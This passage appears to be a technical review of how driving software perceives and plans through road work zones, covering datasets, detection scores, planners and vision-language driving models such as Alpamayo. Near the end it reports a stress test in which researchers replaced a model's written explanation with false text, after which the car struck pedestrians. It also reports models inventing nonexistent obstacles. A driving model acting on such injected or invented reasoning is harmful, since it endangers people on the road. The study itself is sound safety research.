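Carnegie Mellon University's ROADWork is the most widely used collection. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, describes more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. The collection has 7,416 images, and the team took about a third of them with a phone in Pittsburgh and picked the rest from road-inspection videos. They outlined 15 types of object, including cones, drums, arrow boards, workers and police officers, and recorded 360 different sign texts. One person wrote a description of every scene. The team also reconstructed each driver's path from the videos.

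Researchers compare detectors by average precision (AP). A detector outlines objects in an image and gives each outline a label and a confidence score. An outline counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true outline closely enough. Accepting less confident outlines raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP averages precision over the whole range of recall.

Suppose an image contains four cones and the detector outputs four outlines. Ranked from most to least confident, only the third outline is wrong, so the detector misses one cone. Precision is 1 when it finds the first and second cones and 3/4 when it finds the third, and the missed cone counts as 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. Researchers then average this figure over all object types and over ten overlap requirements, from 50 to 95 percent.

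Ghosh and colleagues first tested two open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for any object the user names. They then trained an ordinary detector, Mask R-CNN, on ROADWork. Two years later, in *WorkIng* (2026), Xie, Rößle and colleagues trained a stronger detector, Mask DINO, on the same images and tested the effect of adding simulated ones.

| Detector | Training images | AP on ROADWork |
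|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | General | 2.9 |
| Detic | General | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | ROADWork | 29.9 |
| Mask DINO | Simulated work zones only | 5.7 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork | 38.0 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork and simulated work zones | 43.2 |

The two general detectors missed most of the objects. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the web images and captions used to train such models contain little about work zones. But both detectors date from before 2025, and Xie and colleagues repeated their scores without testing newer general models. The gap may be much smaller for the best models of late 2026.

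AP averages scores across different overlap requirements, and the strictest ones pull it down, so an AP of 30 does not mean that a detector finds 30 percent of the cones. Mask R-CNN scored 48 when an overlap of 50 percent was enough. This looser score is more relevant to driving, because a car rarely needs the exact outline of a cone.

Mask R-CNN scored much higher on large objects (44) than on small ones (16). A 28-inch cone at 645 feet, the stopping distance from 65 mph, would be only seven or eight pixels tall in a ROADWork video frame. A driverless car may have sharper cameras, and it usually has lidar, but a good average score is weak evidence of how well it can detect objects at the distances at which it has to react on a freeway.

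The team also used the detectors to find work zones in other image collections. An image counted as a work zone if it contained at least three objects of at least two types, covering a tenth of the picture. In BDD100K, a large driving dataset, the trained detector picked out 411 images, and 85 percent of them showed work zones. Detic picked out 32, and 52 percent of those did. This rule works for searching an archive, but a car that used it would not recognise a work zone until the objects covered a tenth of the camera image.

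### Signs and invented details

Signs often convey instructions that cones cannot, such as a detour or a merge. When tested on identifying the particular symbol on each sign, the two general detectors scored about 1 and Mask R-CNN scored 17.6. Mask R-CNN's score rose to 25.0 after the researchers pasted cut-out signs into other training images to make rare symbols more common.

Words were easier to read on signs at close range. A general text reader got 56 percent of the words right overall but only 13 percent on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The team then used the trained detector to find each sign, cropped it and doubled its size before running the text reader. Accuracy rose to about 61 percent overall and 35 percent on the small signs. Developers can therefore fix part of the problem by finding and enlarging signs first, without a better text reader. Dirt, graffiti and passing vehicles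 still hid some of the text.

The researchers also asked LLaVA, an early vision-language model, to describe each scene for a planner. They scored its descriptions with SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relations in each one with those in the human description of the same scene.

| Version of LLaVA | SPICE score |
|---|---|
| As released | 9.9 |
| Trained further on ROADWork | 42.7 |
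| Trained further, with a list of objects from the detector | 46.6 |
| Trained further, with a list of objects from human annotators | 49.9 |

The original model produced many vague or false sentences. Further training made the descriptions concise and relevant, but they still mentioned objects that were not in the scene. The detector's list reduced these errors, but the model then left out some real objects and how they were arranged. Either kind of error could mislead a planner. A perfect list of objects raised the score by only about three more points, so finding the objects was not the only difficulty.

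### A paddle that turns from STOP to SLOW

One ROADWork sequence shows why a car needs more than a correct list of objects. A worker on the right side of the road holds up a STOP sign while a truck approaches from the other direction. As the truck passes, the worker turns the sign to SLOW. The worker, the sign and the work vehicle are present throughout, but the correct action changes from waiting to driving on. Ghosh and colleagues add that the car should move only when the sign shows SLOW and the oncoming vehicle has passed.

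Their path test cannot measure this. The researchers drew 20 equally spaced points along the human driver's route, gave the software the first five and asked it to predict the other fifteen. The points have no times attached, so a driver who waits half a minute at the paddle and one who ignores it leave the same path. The first five points also come from after the image was taken, so the software is given the first quarter of the route it should predict, including the fact that the car moved off.

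Within those limits, the results were fairly good. As seen from the camera, 75 percent of the prediction network's paths were within half a degree of the true one, compared with 67 percent when its image-labelling component was trained only on ordinary streets. At 50 metres, half a degree is a sideways error of 44 centimetres, which is usually tolerable. The error in distance along the road can be much larger. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, tilting the line of sight up by half a degree moves a point on the road from 50 metres away to about 70.

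These averages understate how dangerous the failures were. The network sometimes chose the vehicle in front as its destination, and it did poorly where the works blocked most of the road. In one sequence, it predicted a path through work-zone objects and corrected the path only when the car was closer.

### Choosing between good and bad paths

Later work on the same data suggests that software often produces a good path but fails to choose it. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generated 120 candidate paths for each scene. Half were based on the visible road surface, and half also took account of the cones, barriers and signs. In 87 percent of 2,306 scenes, at least one candidate stayed within an average of 10 pixels of the human path, in an image 1,920 pixels wide. But the program that ranked the candidates by their geometry often chose a worse one, and these choices caused 53 percent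 of its error.

The team then had a vision-language model state which side of the road was closed and draw its own path. This path was too imprecise to drive, so the system used it only to adjust its ranking of candidate paths, with a weight of 30 percent. Finally, the system replaced any path that entered the work area, crossed the line of cones or ended on the closed side, provided a similar candidate did none of these. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 8.3 percent and the number of serious violations by 37 percent.

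The vision-language model also showed that a correct reading does not guarantee a correct path. When it named a closed side, it was right 93 percent of the time, yet about 2 percent of the paths it drew ended on the closed side. To address this, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, trained a model on explanations of how the devices affect the route, which cut its average path error on ROADWork by 9 percent. Rewarding the model when its stated manoeuvre matched its path cut the error by a further 3 percent.

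### Poor driving with perfect sight

All of these path tests are open-loop. Several of the ROADWork researchers have since turned the dashcam videos into closed-loop simulations. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the road, traffic and work-zone objects and tested five planners on 512 scenes. The simulator gave each planner the map and the exact position of every object, so a planner could not fail by missing a cone.

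The planners still drove badly. In simulations with traffic that reacted to the car, three planners that had learned from recorded driving scored between 18 and 40 out of 100, one built from hand-written rules scored 54, and one that combined learning with rules scored 60. The learned planners had trained on ordinary city driving, where following the centre of the mapped lane is nearly always right. The rule-based planner also follows lane centres, but its built-in safety checks kept its collision rate below 2 percent.

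The team then changed the scoring so that a planner could use any mapped lane, not just those the human driver had used. With traffic replayed from the recording, the best planner's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, so much of its trouble came from entering the wrong lanes. Some of the penalty may be unfair, because the stricter rule also penalises safe routes that the human happened not to take, and the reconstructed scenes can be 3 to 9 metres out of line with the map. But the researchers had selected only scenes in which the human's drive scored above 90 under the looser rule, so a good score was possible in all of them.

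Better detection would not have helped the five planners. They needed to give the cones priority over the mapped lane.

Before it was trained on ROADWork, a vision-language-action model placed the car an average of 31 centimetres too far to one side over the next four seconds. Training on 3,732 work-zone scenes reduced the error to 11 centimetres. Training on scenes from Los Angeles alone improved the model's overall accuracy in 15 of the 16 other cities. This was an open-loop test, however, so the improvement might not carry over fully to driving.

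### How WZPlanner draws a work zone

In *WZPlanner*, a second Carnegie Mellon group (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) built a small network specifically for work zones and trained it mainly on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network outputs the lane edges, the work zone edges and the path to drive as curves on the ground, so it can represent a row of cones as one continuous edge.

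The training data describe each curve as a third-order polynomial:

x = ay³ + by² + cy + d

y is the distance ahead of the car and x is the distance to one side, both in metres. d sets where the curve starts, c sets its initial direction, and a and b set how it bends. Each curve also has a start and an end. For example, x = 0.012y² − 0.000267y³ describes a path that moves 3.6 metres sideways, about one lane, over 30 metres. It is halfway across at 15 metres and points straight ahead again at 30.

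Four numbers are enough to describe that path, but a third-order curve can switch from bending one way to bending the other only once, so it cannot exactly follow a diversion that moves over one lane and then back. This limit matters less in practice because the network redraws its curves many times a second and can describe the first half of the diversion before the car reaches the second.

The first version of the network, BoundaryFormer, uses queries called slots. Each slot is a set of learned numbers that the network uses to gather information from the most relevant parts of the image. For each slot, the network outputs the four coefficients of one curve, its start and end, its type and the chance that it exists. The slots have no fixed order, so during training an algorithm pairs each output with the true curve it fits best, and the output is then corrected to match that curve.

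At first, the slots also output the driving path. This worked poorly over long distances because slots mainly capture local patterns, such as the next few cones, while a path depends on the whole scene. The researchers therefore added a separate trajectory decoder. It combines a summary of the entire image with the slots' information about edges, gives more weight to edges that probably exist, and outputs several possible paths with a probability for each.

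BoundaryFormer still often labelled work-zone edges as lane edges. In its successor, BoundaryFormer++, ten queries detect only lane edges, six detect only work-zone edges, and one predicts two options for the path. The network predicts each curve's sideways position at 38 distances between 1.5 and 100 metres ahead, instead of four coefficients. It then projects the curve back into the image twice and corrects it against what is visible there. One variant uses only a camera for this, and the other adds lidar.

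To drive, the system receives a command to go left, right or straight on, picks the more probable path that matches the command, and steers towards a point 6 metres ahead. A separate lidar sets the speed in both variants. The maximum speed in metres per second is √(2 × 2.0 × (d − 3)), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle in the car's way. This lets the car brake gently and stop 3 metres short of the obstacle. At its normal speed of 8.9 metres per second (20 mph), the car starts to slow about 23 metres before an obstacle.

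### The driving score

Sahu and colleagues designed 76 work zones in six simulated towns and ran each in clear weather, fog and a storm at night, for a total of 228 routes. A model's driving score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or other infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes.

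This formula can rank a car that hits something above one that stops safely. If a collision multiplied the score by 0.65, a car that finished 95 percent of a route and hit something once would score 62, while a car that stopped safely after 60 percent would score 60. The second car would be better for a road crew, so the score needs to be read alongside the number of collisions.

The team compared its two variants with two general driving models, SimLingo and TransFuser++. The comparison covers the 211 routes for which all four models had valid results when the team stopped adding results. SimLingo is built on a language model and is about 40 times larger than BoundaryFormer++. TransFuser++ combines cameras with lidar.

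| Model | Driving score | Route completed | Routes without fault | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundaryFormer++, camera and lidar | 64.4 | 87% | 34% | 47 |
| BoundaryFormer++, camera | 63.0 | 87% | 31% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 74% | 37% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 50% | 2% | about 244 |

BoundaryFormer++ led because it got farther along its routes. SimLingo kept about 80 percent of the points it earned for progress, compared with 74 percent for BoundaryFormer++. It also finished more routes without any fault, but it got stuck or crashed more often. The order of the four scores stayed the same after the team reran the missing routes and included all 228.

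The smaller model is also much faster. On the same graphics card, BoundaryFormer++ takes about 10 milliseconds for each decision, while SimLingo takes 727 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 20 mph to travel 6.5 metres.

### Was the comparison fair?

BoundaryFormer++ had an advantage because it was trained on about 126,000 images of work zones in two of the simulated towns, and 67 of the 211 shared routes are in those towns. The other routes are on streets outside its training data, but the same designers made their work zones from the same set of cones, barrels, panels and barriers. SimLingo and TransFuser++ were tested as released, with no training on these work zones.

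BoundaryFormer++ did better on familiar streets. On images it had not trained on, its F1 score for drawing the path to within half a metre was 97 percent in the two training towns and 40 percent in the other four. For the edges of work zones, the score fell from 72 to about 17 percent. However, its lead over SimLingo did not depend entirely on the training towns. Going by the published averages, the lidar variant was ahead by 5.4 points in one training town and by about 3.6 points across the other five towns, four of which were new to it.

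The systems also differ in how they control speed. Both BoundaryFormer++ variants, even the one labelled camera-only, use the separate lidar to help them brake, while SimLingo has no lidar. Some of SimLingo's 24 to 26 extra collisions may therefore be due to the missing sensor rather than to a poorer understanding of the work zone. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not separate the two causes.

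The lidar variant's lead of 5.0 points could also be due to chance. Three runs through the same layout in different weather are not independent, so the team treated each of the 64 layouts as a single unit and estimated how much the result would vary with other layouts. The 95 percent interval for the lead was −2.9 to 13.0 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. If the true lead were 5 points, the researchers would need about 160 layouts for the interval to exclude zero.

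The result is good evidence that a small model with the right training can come close to or match a much larger general one while using a fraction of the computation. It does not establish that BoundaryFormer++ drives through work zones better than SimLingo. A fairer test would train SimLingo on the same images, give both models the same speed control, and use work zones designed by a different team.

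The type of layout mattered more than the overall gap between the two systems. The lidar variant beat SimLingo by 13 points on routes with a merge, a detour and a return to the original lane. On simpler lane changes and merges, SimLingo was slightly ahead and finished twice as many routes without fault (34 against 17). An operator choosing between them would need to know which layouts its cars meet most often.

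### From the simulator to the road

High scores in CARLA may not carry over to real roadworks. Xie and colleagues tested this with WorkIng, which combines simulated work zones with recordings from a German motorway where one carriageway was closed and all traffic had moved to the other. They trained two planners on simulated work zones and compared their predicted paths with the real car's. The average error over the next two seconds was between 7.6 and 9.3 metres. After training on the real recordings, it was less than a metre.

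Simulated data helped when the researchers added them to real data. The share of predicted paths that would have hit something fell in every comparison. For one planner, it fell from 2.1 to 1.2 percent in the daytime. This supports using simulation to fill gaps in real recordings, but not to replace them.

WZPlanner's own real-world test was more encouraging, though narrow. After further training on three real drives, BoundaryFormer++ scored 99 percent for the path on a fourth drive, at night. For the edges of the work zone, it scored only 51 percent with a camera and 55 percent with lidar added. The path may have been easy to predict from the road alone, in which case the test is weak evidence that the network could interpret the work zone.

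### Flaggers, night work and national differences

None of these benchmarks measures whether a car waits at a STOP paddle and proceeds on SLOW. ROADWork labels workers and signs but doesn't test hand signals, and Liu and colleagues exclude flagger control because their paths contain no timing. Under the nine object classes in WorkIng's real recordings, a flagger would be a pedestrian. A car could pass a STOP paddle on an empty road and still get a full driving score, unless the benchmark counted that as an infraction.

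*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (Zhang, Ergan and colleagues, 2026), a driving-simulator study, comes closest to testing with a live worker. In one of its three layouts, a person in a virtual-reality headset played a worker setting out cones as the participant approached. The worker could react to the car but did not direct traffic. The 33 drivers, all aged 18 to 34, drove each layout under six conditions, including rain, darkness and a missing warning sign.

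The researchers trained a model to predict a driver's path over the next five seconds. It produced six possible paths, and the best of them was wrong by 1.1 metres on average. The error in use would be larger, because there would be no way to tell in advance which path was best. The model was also trained to predict what drivers did, even if they drove badly. Some participants hit the works or mounted the kerb, and the model would have scored well by predicting that. Such predictions are useful for warning a human driver, but a driverless car should not follow them.

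The layouts were also compact. The standard one had an 8-metre coned area and a warning sign 8 metres before it, whereas the US manual specifies 43 to 85 metres on a city street at 35 mph. Zhang and colleagues note that collisions, unusual stops and unexpected moves by workers are rare in their data.

Tests also include far too little night driving, given that more than half of fatal US work-zone crashes happen in the dark. Nearly all ROADWork images show daylight. WorkIng includes 12.7 kilometres of night driving, and its lidar detector appeared to do as well at night as by day, with an average precision of 78 at night and 76 by day. But the night score excludes pedestrians because the recordings contained only two. The result is therefore good evidence that lidar can detect trucks and barriers at night, but it provides no evidence about people on foot. One planner's average path error rose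 from 62 centimetres by day to 94 at night.

National differences are even less well measured. WorkIng's simulator can set up a work zone under six sets of rules, including those of China, Australia, the United States and the German-speaking countries, but Xie and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on one country's signs works on another's. Their real data all come from one construction site 6 to 7 kilometres long, and they took the training and test sequences from the same drives.

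Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to reuse ROADWork for a project in Berlin but found that most of its 15 object types did not fit German practice or did not mark the edge of the works. They relabelled the images with four types: barriers, cones and two kinds of striped panel, one for passing on the left and one for passing on the right. Cones made up 68 percent of the objects in the relabelled US images but less than 1 percent in the team's own Berlin recordings, because German crews mostly use cones for short-term incidents. Even within the United States, adding more cities to the training data improved ROADWork's detector by 7 points.

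In the Berlin project, Wullrich and colleagues also had to decide how many false alarms to accept. With a low confidence threshold, their detector found about 90 percent of barriers but sometimes reported roadworks that did not exist, which could make a car brake for no reason. They raised the threshold until false alarms almost disappeared, which reduced the share of barriers found to about 75 percent. Most of the missed objects were far away and would have become clear as the car approached. That is acceptable for a system that tracks roadworks only within 50 metres on city streets, but a car travelling at 65 mph needs four times that distance to stop.

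## Driving models that reason in language

In simulation, planners drove badly through work zones even when given the exact position of every cone, because they kept following the mapped lane. A vision-language-action model might avoid this mistake. Developers start with a network that has learned from general text and images what cones, barriers and road workers mean for traffic, then train it to output a driving path. Many of these models also write a short explanation before the path. NVIDIA has published one such family, Alpamayo, and describes its training in detail.

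### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives an example at roadworks in which the car is following a red car along a wet road, with construction barriers and cones ahead.

The tested version uses two forward cameras, one with a 120-degree view and one with a 30-degree telephoto view. An encoder divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that a language model can process like a word. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. At that resolution, a 28-inch cone at a freeway stopping distance of 645 feet would be about three pixels tall in the telephoto image and less than one in the wide image, so the model would have little information about the cone.

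The language model combines these tokens with the car's recent motion and outputs an explanation one token at a time. In the example, the fully trained model's text mentions the cones and moving right to avoid the barriers.

A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each of its layers works from the numbers that the matching layer of the language model calculated for the images, the car's motion and the explanation, not from the finished sentence. The written explanation is therefore only a partial record of the reasoning that influences the path.

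The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in a few steps, a method called flow matching. In training, NVIDIA mixes the human driver's control values, a, with random noise, ε:

a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the human's values. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human's values. On the road, it starts from noise and can take five equal steps in the predicted direction. If a value starts at 0.9 and the human's value is −0.1, the direction is −1, and five steps of −0.2 reach the human's value.

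The result is 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and has to move a metre to the right to clear the barriers. A curvature of 0.01 to the right, which follows a circle with a radius of 100 metres, moves it half a metre sideways in one second. The same curvature to the left for another second moves it the remaining half metre and straightens it. This manoeuvre takes 20 of the 64 pairs.

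### Can general knowledge fill the gap?

Recorded driving shows what people did at past roadworks, but a new site may not resemble any of them. From general text, a model can also learn that crews close a lane to protect people working in it, or that a detour normally leads back to the original road. If it can combine such facts, it might understand a layout that is missing from its driving data. NVIDIA makes this argument for Alpamayo, which it presents as a way to reason through rare situations step by step.

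The evidence from work zones is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that training a model on written explanations reduced path errors on ROADWork. They also tested general models that had no work-zone training. The table compares these models with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL at successive stages of training.

| Model | Average path error, in pixels | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no work-zone training | 18.1 | 19.0% |
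| GPT-5.2, no work-zone training | 16.1 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on paths | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| The same, with explanations and a stated manoeuvre | 11.0 | 11.5% |
| The same, with a reward for matching the path to the manoeuvre | 10.7 | 7.0% |

The general models could detect cones but didn't use them to plan a good path. A version of Qwen3-VL with four times as many parameters as the small one did slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models rely on familiar cues, such as traffic lights and pedestrians, and don't connect cones with driving decisions.

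Part of the gap may come from the output format, because a general model has rarely had to draw a path as pixel coordinates. GPT-5.2 is also about a year old. But the small model's improvement is good evidence that explanations about the right objects help, because they cut both the average error and the share of paths that hit an obstacle.

General driving knowledge can also be wrong for a particular country. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from signs, number plates and road markings. The correct answer for similar scenes may differ by country. For instance, turning right at a red light is often legal in the United States but generally prohibited in Japan.

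Every open-source model's accuracy on the same type of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the errors to not knowing the local rule, rather than to misreading the image. Giving a model the relevant rule corrected many of these errors. However, accuracy fell sharply if the rule was for another country or buried in a long document, because the models applied the rule without checking it against the scene.

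This matters at roadworks because temporary traffic control, such as Germany's striped panels, also varies between countries. Ma and colleagues used contraflow lanes, among other features, to select situations where national rules differ. A car could store the local rules, but its software would have to find the relevant rule and detect when it did not fit the situation.

The team also trained a model to answer without being given the local rules. One copy answered with the handbook, and a second copy learned to match its answers without it. The second copy did at least as well as the original model did when given the rule. This suggests that developers can add local rules through training, although multiple-choice answers do not show whether a car would drive correctly.

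### How NVIDIA makes its explanations

Many older driving datasets contain explanations that are too vague to teach a model how to drive. One label was to follow a construction worker's instructions, but it didn't include those instructions. NVIDIA's replacement, Chain of Causation, links each explanation to a specific decision and the visible reasons for it.

For roadworks, labelling starts half a second before the human driver slows, moves aside or changes lane because of construction objects. The labeller first watches the previous two seconds and lists what might affect the driver, such as cones that narrow the lane. The labeller sees the next six seconds only after making this list, then chooses what the driver did from a fixed set of options, which includes a nudge within the lane and a full lane change. The last step is to write a short text that connects the decision with its causes.

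This order keeps later events out of the explanation. If a flagger's paddle changed to SLOW three seconds after the chosen moment, a labeller who had watched the whole clip might cite SLOW as the reason for a decision the driver made while the paddle still showed STOP.

NVIDIA built a set of 700,000 video segments in this way. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth. To measure quality, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 examples, and its answers agreed with human judgements 92 percent of the time. Because the same kind of model wrote and judged labels, this check could miss errors that it makes in both roles. The labels also give a plausible reason for the driver's action, which may not be the real one.

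### Tying the explanation to the path

Training on these examples teaches a model to write sensible explanations and draw sensible paths, but an explanation may still not match its path. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same scene and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

Three rewards determine the score. For the first, another AI model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. For the second, a simple program converts the path into moves such as "steer right" or "slow down" and gives one point if they match the explanation and zero if they don't. The third is higher for smooth paths that stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions. The table shows how these rewards affect a small version of the model.

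| Training | Path error | Explanation grade | Match between explanation and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With explanation and match rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation improved the text but made the paths slightly worse, and the two matched less often. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have seen an improvement. The match reward corrected this, and the safety reward then reduced close encounters.

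The roadworks example comes from the same experiment. Before reinforcement learning, the model's text described steady driving behind the red car and omitted the barriers. Afterwards, the text mentioned both the barriers and the move to the right.

### Results in recordings, simulation and traffic

In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, the best of six paths from a model trained with explanations was off by an average of 0.87 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained without them. On ordinary scenes the improvement was smaller, from 0.83 to 0.79 metres, which fits the idea that reasoning helps most in unusual situations. The error in actual driving would be larger, because a car has to commit to one of the six paths.

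The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes, each 20 seconds long, in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11 percent of scenes, down from 17 percent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of about one scene, which is well within the stated margins of error. The average distance between events that were the car's fault barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

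The simulation may also miss serious mistakes at roadworks. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, so if the car took the wrong branch of a diversion and then hit something, the collision might not count.

NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention. The company does not say how far the car drove or how many work zones it encountered, and its illustrated example is a turn at a traffic light. The test shows that the system can run in a car, but not how often it fails.

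Later versions are larger and use more cameras. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), released in March, has a newer language model and was trained with reinforcement learning. On 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, which can use up to seven cameras and has 34 billion parameters, including 2 billion for the action expert. NVIDIA compares it with version 1.5 in a technical guide.

| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
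|---|---|---|
| Best-of-six path error over 6.4 seconds, 1,434 difficult samples | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score, 913 scenes (higher is better) | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Driving-reasoning score (higher is better) | 0.414 | 0.433 |

The path error fell by only half a centimetre. The simulation score improved more, but the margins of error overlap. The general model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the reasoning test, higher than either driving model, but GPT-5.2 drew poor paths on ROADWork. These results suggest that general models can be better at explaining a scene than at steering through it.

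NVIDIA's guide shows Alpamayo 2 Super driving in simulation through heavy traffic beside a construction zone, but gives no separate score for roadworks.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a public test for models that plan a path directly from camera images. The Waymo team found its 4,021 rare driving scenes by using rules and language models to sort recordings into 11 categories. For construction, the team looked for closures that changed the route, people in uniform directing traffic, and road surfaces disrupted by works.

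In one sample of 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 percent of that, leaving 0.03 percent of the sample. The three largest categories are intersections, debris and pedestrians, so construction can make up at most a quarter of the dataset. Waymo ranks entries by their average score over the 11 categories, which gives construction about 9 percent of the weight.

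*nuReasoning* (2026) has a larger share of roadworks, with work zones prominent among its 20,000 rare-event clips. Most of the clips are moderately difficult, with 81 percent rated 5 or 6 out of 10.

Waymo's raters choose the moment in each scene when the driver must make an important decision. Software proposes up to 64 paths. The raters pick three from a smaller selection of these and score each from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or poor progress. At least one path must score 6 or more. Scoring three paths allows for several good answers, such as waiting behind a truck at roadworks or passing it slowly.

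A model gets the full score of a rated path if its own path is close enough to it. At 11 metres per second or more, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. For a larger error, the score is:

score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here s is the raters' score and r is the error divided by the allowance, in whichever direction gives the larger result. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect one after three seconds gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, and a path 1.5 metres to the side gets 3.2. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds but never falls below 4 out of 10, even for a path straight into a trench.

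Six entries from 2025 scored as follows.

| Entry | Writes out its reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

Poutine was the best of these, but models with and without written reasoning alternate in the ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model learn from several different datasets. They also note that Poutine's reward in reinforcement learning was based on the raters' score, whereas AutoVLA's was based on the distance from the recorded path. Some of Poutine's lead may therefore come from training on the test's own scoring system. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, so newer entries may have done better.

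### Does the explanation control the car?

A model's explanation can match its driving path without influencing it, because both may be responses to the same image. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested for influence by replacing a model's explanation and leaving everything else unchanged. If the path changes to fit the new text, the text influences the path.

The Uber team first replaced each model's text with the same text, which changed nothing. It then gave Alpamayo 1.5 false explanations on an empty simulated road. Text about a pedestrian shortened the predicted path over the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After driving with the text about a car for 5.9 seconds, the model was 20 metres behind where it would normally have been.

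By contrast, ORION, another openly published driving model, changed its path in response to text regardless of the text's meaning. One of its braking explanations shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" written repeatedly shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Simply comparing each model's words with its actions would have reversed the ranking. ORION's stated speed changes matched its driving in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, the match rate fell as low as 13 percent near a stopped car, partly because its text still called for braking after the vehicle it was driving had almost stopped.

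An explanation that influences the driving is dangerous when it is wrong. The researchers placed obstacles on the road and made Alpamayo's text describe the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it had avoided all of these obstacles.

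The samples are small, and the simulated images differ from the real video NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on, so Nguyen and colleagues consider the effect sizes an upper limit. The pattern is still worrying for roadworks, where a flagger at the edge of the lane is much less noticeable than a stopped car. If the explanation wrongly described the lane as open, it might override the weak visual evidence.

A model's path can match its stated manoeuvre and still be unsafe. For example, a model can state that it will steer left and then steer left into a closed lane. After Jiang and colleagues rewarded agreement between the text and the path, their model's path matched its stated manoeuvre 100 percent of the time, up from 80 percent, but 7 percent of the paths still hit an obstacle.

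Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking explanations for false details before they reach the path decoder, or limiting their influence on safety-critical decisions. In a work zone, such a limit could let an explanation slow or stop the car but never cancel braking for a person the sensors had detected.

### Details that are not in the scene

Language models learn which words usually occur together, and this can lead them to describe a typical road instead of the actual one. In 60 to 72 percent of cases where a pedestrian stood in ORION's lane more than 10 metres ahead, its text mentioned objects that weren't there. Alpamayo's rate in the pedestrian tests was about 3 to 21 percent.

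Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on an empty suburban road in all four trials, and its explanations cited speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced these explanations with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time. At roadworks, an invented obstacle could leave a car blocking the only open lane.

Leaving out a real object can be worse. NVIDIA's early model described ordinary traffic and missed the construction barriers. General models in Jiang and colleagues' study similarly relied on familiar cues. To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues ran separate detectors over their training images and gave the labelling model a list of the detected objects and their positions. The labelling model's explanations then referred to particular cones and barriers, rather than just a construction zone ahead.

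This reduced the final model's average path error by about 4 percent and the share of paths that hit an obstacle from 7.8 to 7.0 percent. The model did not receive the detectors' lists while predicting paths, so it could still miss an object or detect one that was not there.

### Slow reasoning and fast driving

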